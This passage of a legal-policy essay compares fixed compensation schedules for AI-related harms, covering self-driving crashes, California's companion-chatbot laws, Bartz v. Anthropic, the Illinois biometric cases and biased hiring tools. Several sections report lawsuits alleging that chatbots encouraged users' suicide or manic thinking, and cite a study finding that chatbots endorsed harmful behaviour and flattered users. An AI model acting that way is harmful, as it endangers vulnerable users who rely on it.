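| Source of the sum | Payment for the death |
|---|---|
| Miami jury | $59 million to the parents, with about $19.5 million of it from Tesla |
| Spain's baremo, at 2015 rates | €140,000 to the parents, plus separate sums for any siblings |
| Diyya in the UAE | 200,000 dirhams (about $54,000) to the heirs |
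| Bereavement damages in England and Wales | Nothing, because parents qualify only if the child was under 18 |

Angulo's compensation is harder to compare. Under the baremo, it would depend on the points for each injury, his age, his income and any care he needed. For a very severe injury, the total can exceed a million euros, though it would still be far less than $70 million.

The jury's figure for the death was hundreds of times the Spanish one, so a company's payment for the same mistake would depend mostly on where it happened. No calculation can show that either figure is the true value of losing a daughter. A schedule would protect families from low jury awards and companies from high ones, but with American verdicts this high, companies would probably gain more.

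### Deterrence without punitive damages

Without punitive damages, Tesla would have owed $200 million less, and a schedule set at Spanish levels would have removed most of the rest. For a company that sells millions of cars, the remaining sum is too small to justify much spending on safety.

Low sums can weaken deterrence for minor injuries too. Suppose Parliament extended the whiplash tariff to driverless cars, and a robotaxi company could spend £1.5 million on braking software that would prevent 1,000 eight-month neck injuries. At £965 each, the company would save £965,000 in damages for pain and suffering, so it wouldn't buy the software unless it also expected large savings on repairs and lost wages. At the old average of about £2,600, it would save £2.6 million and buy the software. A tariff gives companies the right incentives only if its sums match the average harm. The Ministry of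 Justice acknowledges that it set the whiplash sums partly to control the cost of claims and lower premiums.

The British system could weaken the incentive further, because the insurer pays first. An insurer that has paid £965 may decide that recovering the money from the manufacturer would cost more than it brings in. The manufacturer would then pay nothing directly. Insurers could still combine many small claims, or charge more to insure a model with a bad record, which would make that model harder to sell.

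The case for punitive damages is strongest when a company often escapes paying. According to *Punitive Damages* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), an injurer that pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes should pay four times the loss in that case, so that it bears the full cost of its conduct. This is a weak argument for punishing a robotaxi company, since its cars are easy to identify and there is no driver to blame, but a stronger one for punishing makers of driver-assistance systems, because the person behind the wheel usually takes the blame. The size of a tariff also hardly matters if a company can hide the evidence, and the plaintiffs in the Tesla case said that the company had withheld crash data, which their own expert later recovered.

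Defenders of a tariff without punitive damages can reply that safety regulators are better at deterrence because they don't have to wait for an injury. Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 after some drove past stopped school buses. Nobody had reported an injury, so a court would have had no damages to award, but the problem could have killed a child. Unlike a lawsuit over a single crash, a recall can also fix every car in a fleet.

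Recalls do not always work. Austin's school district reported that Waymo's cars kept passing its buses after the company first updated the software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to improve Autopilot's warnings to drivers. The following April, federal regulators began investigating whether the fix was adequate, because updated cars were still crashing. The recall came more than four years after Benavides died. Regulators may lack staff or face political pressure, and a lawsuit lets victims act when officials don't.

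Regulation could replace punitive damages if regulators had good information and could impose penalties big enough to matter to a large company. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company answerable for how each approved self-driving car behaves, although much of the system still depended on later regulations when the Act passed. Kennedys (2024) describes these companies' duties to provide information so that the government can monitor safety and insurers can assess claims. Insurers will need a car's data to check whether it was driving itself when it crashed. Penalties for withholding that data would probably improve both safety and compensation more than raising the whiplash tariff would.

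## Companion chatbots: a flat sum per violation

California already has a fixed sum for some injuries caused by AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, lets a person injured by a violation recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that hold human-like conversations, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many sessions. Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters, fits this definition, and general assistants such as ChatGPT may too. Unlike the whiplash tariff and the Spanish baremo, which set sums for injuries, this law sets a sum for the company's breach of a duty.

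### What an injured user must prove

The duties fall on the operator, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is AI. The operator may not let the chatbot engage with users without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must also warn that these chatbots may not suit some minors. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

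The user first has to show that the operator broke one of these duties. If the breach is a missing notice, the user does not have to prove carelessness. If a chatbot harms someone while its operator has every required safeguard in place, the operator owes nothing under SB 243.

The user must also have suffered "injury in fact", a term from the American rules on who may bring a lawsuit that means a real and personal harm. The law firm ZwillGen notes that this harm doesn't have to be financial. It must still result from the violation, so someone who never saw an AI notice but always knew they were talking to a machine would probably get nothing. Legislators gave the right to sue to "a person", not only to a user, so a parent could argue that a child's death injured them too.

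The $1,000 is a minimum. Someone with $40,000 in therapy bills and lost wages can claim the full $40,000 but can't add the $1,000 to it, whereas heirs in the UAE can now claim other losses on top of the diyya.

Legislators set the same sum for every violation, whether the harm is a week of lost sleep or a suicide attempt. This minimum therefore mostly helps people whose losses are small or hard to prove, and courts still have to value serious injuries one by one.

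Finally, the operator must pay a successful claimant's reasonable legal fees. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyer, and few lawyers would take on a $3,000 claim on those terms. If a lawyer spent 60 hours on such a case at $500 an hour and won, the operator would owe the user $3,000 plus $30,000 in fees. For small claims, this right to recover fees, which most English whiplash claimants lack, probably does more than the fixed sum to make a lawsuit possible.

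### Counting one user's violations

SB 243 does not define a violation. Suppose that from February through May 2026, a 16-year-old girl has 80 sessions with a companion chatbot. It sends her an average of 50 messages per session, or 4,000 in total. The operator knows her age but has no suicide protocol, never discloses that the chatbot is AI and never reminds her to take a break. She becomes ill as a result.

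| Counted unit | Violations | Fixed sum | Award if actual damages are $2,000 | Award if actual damages are $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed safeguard | 3 | $3,000 | $3,000 | $500,000 |
| Session | 80 | $80,000 | $80,000 | $500,000 |
| Message | 4,000 | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 |

What courts count as one violation changes the total award by a factor of more than 1,300. It also determines whether the severity of the injury affects the award. If courts count each message, a mildly distressed user and a gravely ill one with the same number of messages both get $4 million.

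Her lawyers could find some support in the statute's wording for counting each message as a violation. An operator without a protocol must prevent the chatbot from "engaging with users", and every reply is arguably an engagement. But this would turn one missing protocol into 4,000 violations, and it is hard to believe that legislators intended that. The operator could also argue that most of the messages had nothing to do with her injury.

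A mixed count seems closest to the text, because telling a minor that the chatbot is AI is a single act, while break reminders and crisis referrals are required repeatedly. If ten sessions lasted between three and six hours, and the girl expressed suicidal thoughts on six occasions, the operator missed one disclosure, ten reminders and six referrals. At $1,000 per violation, those 17 violations total $17,000.

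Lawyers have faced the same problem with data-privacy laws. *Quantifying Violations* (2021) considers other units, including the number of consumers affected and the number of days a violation lasted. Counting consumers would give the girl $1,000, and counting days would give her $120,000.

No court appears to have decided how to count violations of SB 243, but two California cases offer some guidance. In the first, a nursing home resident sued under a law that made the home liable for "up to" $500, without saying whether that meant per violation or per lawsuit. The jury found 382 violations and awarded $250 for each, a total of $95,500. In *Jarman v. HCR ManorCare, Inc* (opinion by Chin, 2020), the state's Supreme Court held by five votes to two that the $500 limit applied to the whole lawsuit. The ruling apparently wiped out nearly the whole award, according to At the Lectern's *Divided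 Supreme Court limits private remedies against skilled nursing facilities* (2020). Legislators later rewrote the law to apply the sum to each violation. SB 243 already says "per violation", so a chatbot operator would struggle to use this case to limit a user to $1,000 in total.

The second case helps users more. California's attorney general sued Ashford University over misleading sales calls, under consumer laws that allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation but don't specify how to count violations either. *Cal. appeals court affirms use of statistical sampling* (2024) describes how an expert examined a random sample of 2,234 calls, from which the trial court estimated a total of 1,243,099 misleading calls. According to the law firm Severson, the appeals court allowed the trial court to count each call separately, even when one person received several.

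However, the Ashford judge could choose any penalty up to $2,500 and chose $9 per call, whereas a judge applying SB 243 can't lower the $1,000. Because the sum is fixed, an operator facing an enormous total would have to persuade the court to count fewer violations, or argue that the award is so disproportionate that it violates the constitutional right to due process. Legislators could have avoided most of these disputes by defining what counts as one violation or capping the total for each user.

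### The 2026 amendment

California changed the rules again in September 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, although it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are suing the company over his suicide.

The new law requires much more of operators that allow children to use their chatbots. By default, a child can chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the new duties start on 1 July (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026).

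Adam's Law does not settle how to count violations. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) keeps the $1,000 clause but deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, under which an injured child could receive at least $1,000. Children harmed by breaches of the new duties can claim only actual damages, legal fees and court orders. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress".

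A child can still claim the fixed sum for breaches of SB 243's remaining duties, including the suicide protocol. If the girl in the example had the same experience in late 2027, only the missing protocol would clearly still count, and her total for missed safeguards would fall from $3,000 to $1,000. SB 1119 as written also appears to leave a gap from January to July 2027, after the old duties toward minors end and before the new ones begin.

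Earlier drafts of the bill would have let children seek punitive damages, but legislators removed that provision (CalMatters bill history). Families can still seek punitive damages in ordinary tort suits.

### Why a penalty does not compensate anyone

Two bills pending in New Jersey set higher sums than SB 243, but the money would not go to users. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) describes both.

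| Law or bill | Fixed sum | Who gets it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | $1,000 per violation, as a floor | The injured person | In force |
| California Adam's Law | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional | The prosecutor's office or a state enforcement fund | Most duties start in July 2027 |
| New Jersey A5607 | $5,000 per violation | The state | In committee |
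| New Jersey A5090 | $20,000 per violation | The state | In committee |

Suppose a chatbot's failure leads to a hospital stay that costs the user $30,000. Under A5090, the operator could owe New Jersey $20,000, but the user would still have a $30,000 bill. Even the Norman murdrum gave the dead man's relatives a share. To recover the $30,000, the user would need to bring a separate legal claim and prove the loss. The penalty depends on the number of violations, so it would be the same if the hospital bill were $300,000.

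Penalties can still deter a company when no single user could prove a loss, and officials can bring the case without waiting for an injured person to find a lawyer. In 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls this the first state action against an AI chatbot. Even if Kentucky wins, a family that wants compensation will probably have to bring its own case.

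A5607 would help users more through its liability rule than through its penalty. It would make providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care, whereas A5090 gives companies a defense if they made reasonable efforts to prevent violations. Under A5607, users could sue for actual damages and legal fees. It would also cover customer-service and general-purpose chatbots, and the businesses that distribute them.

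New Jersey's A5607 follows the People-First Chatbot model bill, which the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group. A committee approved A5607 in October 2026 by five votes to one, with one abstention, and sent it to the Assembly's Appropriations Committee. The bill would make liability easier to establish than in California, where operators are liable only for breaching listed duties. But it would leave courts to value each injury, whereas California sets a minimum payment. Injured users would do better under a law that combined New Jersey's easier route to liability with California's minimum payment.

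A5607 generally bars providers from keeping chat logs for more than two years. This protects privacy but could hurt children's claims, because children can often sue years after an injury and the log may be the best evidence of what happened. Adam's Law instead requires operators to preserve, for at least three years, conversations that indicate a serious risk of self-harm.

### The suicide and self-harm lawsuits

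Most families have sued under ordinary tort law, often over events that happened before SB 243 took effect. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the case continue. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than ideas expressed in it.

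In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle Garcia's case and suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. Other families can't use the settlement to estimate what their own cases are worth, but a published tariff would at least give them a figure.

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denied responsibility in November, arguing that he had broken its terms of use, that his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

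More suits have followed. In one from July 2026, a man with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt*). A mother claims that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

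The Raine case also shows how badly a sum per violation can fit such a harm. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content. If SB 243 had applied and a court had counted each flagged message as a violation, the fixed sum would have been $377,000. But OpenAI could have cited its repeated referrals as evidence that it maintained a protocol, and the court might then have found no violation of that duty. The fixed sum depends on whether the company had the required safeguards, not on whether the chatbot said something dangerous.

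### When the harm runs through the user's own mind

Causation is harder to prove in a chatbot case than when a robot crushes a hand, because the user's illness, other events in their life and their own decisions all come between the conversation and the harm. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation. They make exceptions, for example when the defendant brought on the mental condition that led to the suicide or had a special duty to prevent it. Families suing over a suicide will need to show that their case fits such an exception or persuade courts to widen the exceptions.

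OpenAI made a related argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It said that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

A user's earlier illness does not automatically defeat a claim, as Shavell's hemophilia example shows. But the injurer owes nothing for harm that would have happened anyway. In the bipolar man's case, the court may have to estimate how ill he would have become without ChatGPT. A tariff entry for a manic episode would not remove this problem unless its drafters had decided whether to pay for the whole episode or only for the part the chatbot caused.

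Research on chatbots can help show that such harm is possible. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of Adam's Law, cites a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49 percent more often than human answers did. After even one conversation with a flattering chatbot, participants were more convinced that they were right in a dispute. Greater certainty in a dispute is quite different from suicide, but the finding supports the claim that a chatbot can strengthen a bad idea.

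Companion chatbots may also help some users. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* mentions a study in which 3 percent of young adults who used a companion chatbot credited it with temporarily stopping suicidal thoughts. These are users' own accounts, so they are weak evidence of how many lives the product saved. But if chatbots help some people and harm others, a court cannot infer from population figures what happened to one person.

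SB 243 may ease the problem slightly. A family that can't prove that a missing crisis referral caused a death might still prove that it prolonged the user's distress, and that could be enough for the $1,000. Legislators could go further by presuming causation in listed circumstances, as some vaccine compensation schemes do.

### Grading a psychiatric injury

If a court accepted that a chatbot had caused a user's depression, a tariff graded by severity would need a way to tell mild cases from severe ones. Judges in England and Wales already have such a scale in the Judicial College Guidelines, which give typical ranges of damages for pain and suffering. The figures below come from the 2024 edition and include the loss of a thumb for comparison.

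| Injury | How the Guidelines describe it | Range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe psychiatric injury | Marked problems and a very poor prognosis | £66,920 to £141,240 | 2.1 |
| Moderately severe | Significant problems but a much better prognosis | £23,270 to £66,920 | 2.9 |
| Moderate | Marked improvement by trial and a good prognosis | £7,150 to £23,270 | 3.3 |
| Less severe | Depends on the length of the illness and its effect on sleep and daily activities | £1,880 to £7,150 | 3.8 |
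| Loss of a thumb | | £43,350 to £66,920 | 1.5 |

The scale works to some extent, since the most severe cases are easy to tell from the least severe. But the psychiatric ranges are proportionally wider than the range for a thumb, and it is harder to decide which one applies. Judges consider the victim's ability to cope with work and education, their relationships, whether treatment will help, how vulnerable they will be in future, their prognosis and whether they sought medical help. Several of these factors are predictions, and the rest depend partly on what the victim was like before the injury.

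Suppose the 16-year-old stopped going to school and dropped her friends. If she has largely recovered by the trial, her injury is moderate and might bring £10,000. If she is still ill but likely to improve, it is moderately severe and might bring £40,000. Her lawyers and the operator's would each hire a psychiatrist to argue about which category applies, an expense that a tariff should avoid.

The width of the ranges exaggerates the difference somewhat, because the Guidelines divide all general psychiatric injury into four bands but have many separate entries for hands and fingers. Drafters could add more psychiatric bands, but only if experts could reliably tell them apart. In the American Psychiatric Association's field trials for its 2013 diagnostic manual, pairs of clinicians separately interviewed the same patients. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement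 was only 0.28 for major depression, compared with 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder. A tariff might therefore work reasonably well for some conditions but badly for depression, which chatbot users are likely to claim for.

Adam's Law avoids grading distress by requiring only that it be "serious". Gonzalez (2026), in *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR*, notes that legislators did not define the term. In negligence cases, California courts use it for distress that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with. That test could be unfair to a vulnerable teenager if a court decided that a more resilient one would have stopped using the app.

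Another option is to pay for consequences that other people can check, much as the Frisians graded a skull wound by its depth. At the 2015 daily rates in Spain's schedule, ten days in hospital and another 60 days away from normal life would pay €3,870, and the two sides' doctors would have less to dispute. But a user who hid the illness or couldn't afford treatment would have few records and might get almost nothing. Daily payments also wouldn't cover lasting damage, so someone would still have to assess the worst cases individually.

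## Pirated books and face scans: fixed sums multiplied across millions

In the United States, statutes set a sum or a range for each violation involving copied books or scanned faces, so a single claim is easier to value than one for psychiatric injury. But an amount that looks modest for one book or one face can exceed everything a company owns once a court multiplies it by the number of books or people affected.

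### The price of a pirated book

An American copyright owner can claim either actual losses plus the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier for letting owners choose at any time before final judgment. Under the US Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2025), the court awards between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and an anthology of forty stories counts as one work. The court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that the copying was illegal.

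Within these limits the court awards whatever it "considers just", and Samuelson and Wheatland complain that the law gives almost no guidance on where in the range an award should fall. Even without the $200 exception, the maximum is 200 times the minimum.

This range applied in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in 2024 against the maker of the Claude chatbot. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup ruled in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Under that ruling, a company that bought a copy of every book it trained on would owe the authors nothing. Anthropic said in the settlement that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on the two pirate collections in the case.

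The damages are therefore for how Anthropic got the books, and don't compensate authors for competition from Claude's writing. An author who loses half their readers to chatbots is owed the same amount as one who loses none. Authors still have the right to sue over Claude's output.

A federal judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books, or about $3,000 each. The settlement covers only books that have a standard identification number and that the owner registered with the US Copyright Office in time. The court refused requests to add more books, including requests from several Italian publishers. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) notes that owners outside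 the settlement can still sue, and some have. But an owner who registered too late generally can't claim statutory damages, and the loss they can prove from one pirated copy may be the price of a paperback.

By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3 percent of the listed books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) cites estimates that participation in class actions averages below 10 percent. Copyright registrations probably explain much of the difference, because they helped the administrator get notices to potential owners of 99.5 percent of the books. The $3,000 payment was also large enough to make filing a claim worthwhile.

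The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.5 million, from an original request of $300 million. After those fees and the roughly $21 million the lawyers requested for expenses, about $1.38 billion would remain, or around $3,100 for each claimed book. Authors often have to share that amount with their publishers. The Bartz v Anthropic Settlement Site listed the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date for the first payments, covering about 70 percent of each award.

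### Bargaining across a 200-fold range

If the case had gone to trial, the total would have depended almost entirely on which figure in the range the jury chose.

| Award per book | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,000, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful infringement | $72.4 billion |

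Suppose both sides thought the jury had a 98 percent chance of awarding the minimum and a 2 percent chance of awarding the maximum. The expected award would be about $1.8 billion, and four-fifths of it would come from the 2 percent chance. A defendant in this position may pay a great deal to avoid an outcome it considers very unlikely.

The maximum award was worth less to the authors than $72 billion, because Anthropic could hardly have paid that much in 2025. They also risked getting nothing, because Anthropic had asked an appeals court to review the decision to let them sue as a group, and few could have afforded to sue alone. A judge might also have reduced a huge verdict on constitutional grounds. These risks help explain why the parties settled at four times the minimum and 2 percent of the maximum.

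Many objectors thought $1.5 billion was too little when the law allowed $150,000 per book. The court replied that they had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial, and noted that the most common award in copyright cases is $750. Most owners apparently agreed, since only 350 validly opted out, withdrawing 1,802 books.

It is hard to say whether $3,000 is the right amount. If a legal copy costs $20, the payment is 150 times the lost sale. Polinsky and Shavell's argument for punitive damages could justify that multiple if pirates had to pay for only one in 150 of the books they took. The $3,000 instead came from a negotiation over a range of damages that legislators set before anyone was downloading books by the million.

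A single fixed price would have made the case easier to settle, but any mistake in the price would have been multiplied across every book. If legislators set a tariff of $3,000 when $300 would have been right, the overcharge is $2,700 for one book and $1.3 billion for all the books in *Bartz*.

### One worker, 1,500 finger scans

Illinois set a narrower range of damages in its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which generally requires a company to get written consent before collecting someone's fingerprints or face measurements. The Act's damages section, *Right of action*, sets $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual damages if those are higher. The state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself.

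Latrina Cothron worked for White Castle, a hamburger chain, and had to scan her finger to use a work computer and see her weekly pay stub. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a claim arises "with every scan or transmission" (Wolak and Martinez, *That's a Super-Sized Sack of Sliders*). Three of the seven judges disagreed. One of them, Overstreet, calculated that Cothron could have made more than 1,500 scans in the five years the claim covered (*Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc*, 2023). At $5,000 each, 1,500 scans come to $7.5 million for one employee, who had not alleged that anyone stole or misused her data.

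White Castle estimated that it might owe more than $17 billion to as many as 9,500 current and former workers. The possible totals for that many workers show how much depends on the counted unit:

| Counted unit | At $1,000 | At $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | $9.5 million | $47.5 million |
| Scan, at 1,500 per worker | $14.25 billion | $71.25 billion |

The majority accepted that its reading could have harsh results. It thought trial judges could award less, because the Act says only that a winner "may" recover these sums. It also invited legislators to clarify the law. Overstreet objected that the majority had given judges no standard for choosing a lower figure. A company could no longer tell whether it would owe nothing or go bankrupt, which defeats the purpose of having fixed sums.

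Overstreet also described a case in which a jury found that the railroad BNSF had violated the Act 45,600 times, once for each truck driver in the class. At $5,000 per driver, the award was $228 million. The drivers then asked the judge to count 136,800 violations, which would have tripled the award. The judge instead threw it out so that a jury could decide the amount, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

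Legislators changed the law in August 2024. If a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method, that person can now get "at most, one recovery". The same limit applies to repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

The amendment did not mention cases already in court. In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided in April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and two neighboring states, applied the limit to those cases too. It reasoned that legislators had changed only the remedy, not companies' duties. Before the ruling, Reginald Clay, a truck driver with about 1,500 scans, had a claim worth up to $7.5 million. Such claims are now worth at most $5,000 per person, according to Maatman, Ryan and Zmick's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*.

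*Steps For Employers After 7th Circ. BIPA Retroactivity Ruling* (Duffy, Ortiz and Moore, 2026) notes that workers may still be able to claim separate sums for different collection methods and different recipients. Suppose an employer scans a worker's fingerprint at the time clock and face at the door, and sends each scan to a different vendor. The worker might claim four sums, or $20,000 if the employer was reckless. The amendment also doesn't expressly limit claims over other duties, such as keeping the data secure. Illinois's own courts have final authority over Illinois law, so they could still reject the Seventh Circuit's reading for older cases.

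Counting people makes more sense than counting scans, because the thousandth scan of a finger reveals little that the first did not. But once an employer has scanned everyone without consent, it owes no more fixed sums if it continues for another five years. A sum per person per year would give it a reason to stop. California's chatbot law allows $1,000 per violation and has no limit like the one in the Illinois amendment, so California courts may face arguments over whether each message is a separate violation, as Illinois courts did with scans.

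### Shares in Clearview instead of cash

Limiting damages to one sum per person doesn't help much when there are hundreds of millions of people. Clearview AI copied photographs from public websites and used AI to convert the faces into measurements. A customer who uploads a stranger's picture gets other photographs of that person, with links that can reveal a name, friends or political views. The plaintiffs claimed to represent almost everyone whose face had been online, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*.

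If Clearview had scanned all of Illinois's roughly 12.5 million residents, $1,000 each would come to $12.5 billion. A retired judge who mediated the case reported that the company couldn't pay even tens of millions. The parties agreed instead to give the class the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview if the company went public or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could also sell the stake or, until September 2027, demand 17 percent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (opinion by Hamilton, 2026) puts the company's estimated value in January 2024 at $225 million, which made the stake worth $51.75 million.

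The lawyers divided this money by state. The rough amounts below assume that the class includes every US resident, and they ignore legal fees.

| Where the person lived | Shares each | If everyone claimed | If one in a hundred claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 10 | 72 cents | $72 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 5 | 36 cents | $36 |
| Anywhere else | 1 | 7 cents | $7 |

Residents of Illinois got the most because their state's law gave them the strongest claims. The fixed sum of $1,000 affected how the parties split the money, even though nobody was going to receive that much.

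All eight original class representatives rejected the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. The consumer group Public Citizen objected on behalf of two class members that people might receive nothing, and that the deal asked them to endorse the activity they were suing over, because their payment would grow if Clearview sold more face searches. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia supported the appeal, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*. Schaack (2025), in *Injury Equity*, also criticizes such settlements for turning victims into shareholders. The main argument for the deal was that a bankrupt Clearview would have paid its secured lenders first and might have had nothing left for the class.

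On 13 July 2026, the Seventh Circuit set aside the approval of the settlement because everyone who had agreed to it on behalf of the class belonged to a group receiving five or ten shares. People from the other 46 states had no representative when the lawyers decided to give them one share. The judges thought that the Illinois claims were probably stronger, but they couldn't tell whether they were ten times stronger. They saw no inherent problem with paying people through a stake in the company or leaving Clearview free to continue its business. The case is open again, as Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports, and the parties must negotiate a new settlement or prepare for trial.

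Legislators could prevent some of this by specifying in the tariff how victims share the money when the company can't pay everyone in full. Reducing every payment by the same percentage would be the simplest rule, though it would require one national schedule instead of fifty state ones.

### How large a total the Constitution allows

Clearview's finances limit the damages in practice. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits them, although nobody knows exactly where that limit is.

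In 1919, the Supreme Court let a passenger collect $75 from a railroad that had overcharged her by 66 cents. The basic test comes from that case: an award is unconstitutional only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". Legislators therefore have a lot of freedom to set a sum well above the actual loss, at least when there is only one victim.

In *Wakefield v. ViSalus*, a jury found that the marketing company ViSalus had made 1,850,440 illegal prerecorded calls. At the minimum of $500 per call, the total was $925,220,000. According to Advocate Magazine's *Appellate Report*, ViSalus did not dispute that $500 was acceptable for one call, but argued that the total was excessive. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a total can violate due process even if each sum in it is lawful. It sent the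 case back for the trial court to decide whether this total did. Klotz (2024) explains in *Questions Persist After Ruling Skirts $925M TCPA Award Issue* that the next ruling avoided the question.

Another court reduced an award to New York shoppers who won a case over deceptive advertising for a drink called Joint Juice. The law sets damages at $500 per violation, which came to about $83 million, and the trial judge cut this to $8.3 million. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit told the judge to reconsider because the reduction had relied on a test meant for punitive damages, according to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit gives plaintiffs second chance at $91 million in statutory damages* (2024). Under the *Wakefield* test, judges instead consider factors such as how blameworthy the defendant was, whether the violations were merely technical, and what courts awarded in similar cases. In March 2025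 the judge applied that test and arrived at $8.3 million again.

This works out at $50 per violation, a tenth of the statutory amount. A blog post about the ruling, *court once again reduces false advertising statutory damages award* (2025), remarks that the constitutional argument "never works in copyright". In 2013, for example, an appeals court upheld a $675,000 award against a student who had shared 30 songs. Anthropic therefore could not have counted on a judge to reduce a very large verdict.

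Judges have good reason to limit totals, since a sum chosen for one annoying phone call may make no sense as a punishment for two million. But a company then pays less per victim because it had more victims. Judges also decide on the limit only after a verdict, so neither side can use it to estimate what a case is worth.

Legislators can set a limit themselves instead. The federal Truth in Lending Act, for instance, caps statutory damages in a class action at $1 million or 1 percent of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. Such a cap is predictable, but once a company reaches it, further victims add nothing to the statutory damages it owes.

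A declining scale would avoid that. Suppose an AI tariff charged $1,000 per person for the first 10,000 people and $50 for each one after that. A company that wronged 10 million people would owe about $510 million instead of $10 billion. If the victims shared the money equally, each would get about $51, and the company would still save money by stopping sooner.

### Harm with no identifiable victim

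An administrator can look up who owns a book, and could in theory use Clearview's database to find the people in it. But some AI systems cause harm spread so thinly that nobody can say who suffered it.

Suppose many employers use the same AI tool to screen job applicants, and in one year it screens 500,000 people over 50. A fair tool would have selected 10 percent of them for interviews, but this one is slightly biased and selects 9 percent, so 5,000 people miss an interview they should have had. If an interview is worth $4,000 on average, counting the chance that it leads to a job, their total loss is $20 million.

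None of them could win an ordinary lawsuit. The tool rejected 455,000 older applicants, and a fair one would have rejected 450,000 of them. The chance that any particular person lost an interview because of the bias is therefore about 1 percent, whereas a civil court normally requires more than 50 percent. An employer with 500 older applicants would probably not notice the bias, because it would interview about 45 of them instead of 50, a difference that could easily be luck. Only someone with data from many employers could detect it.

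A tariff could avoid the problem of proof by fixing a sum for everyone the tool screened. Legislators could also direct the money to a public body or let a regulator impose a fine. The table applies each option to the example.

| | Sum per person | Payment to a public body | Regulatory fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $40 for each of 500,000 people | $20 million | $80 million, if regulators catch one case in four |
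| Who gets the money | Every older applicant who claims | For example, a job service for older workers | The treasury |
| What the 5,000 get | $40 each, for an average loss of $4,000 | Perhaps some help finding work | Nothing |

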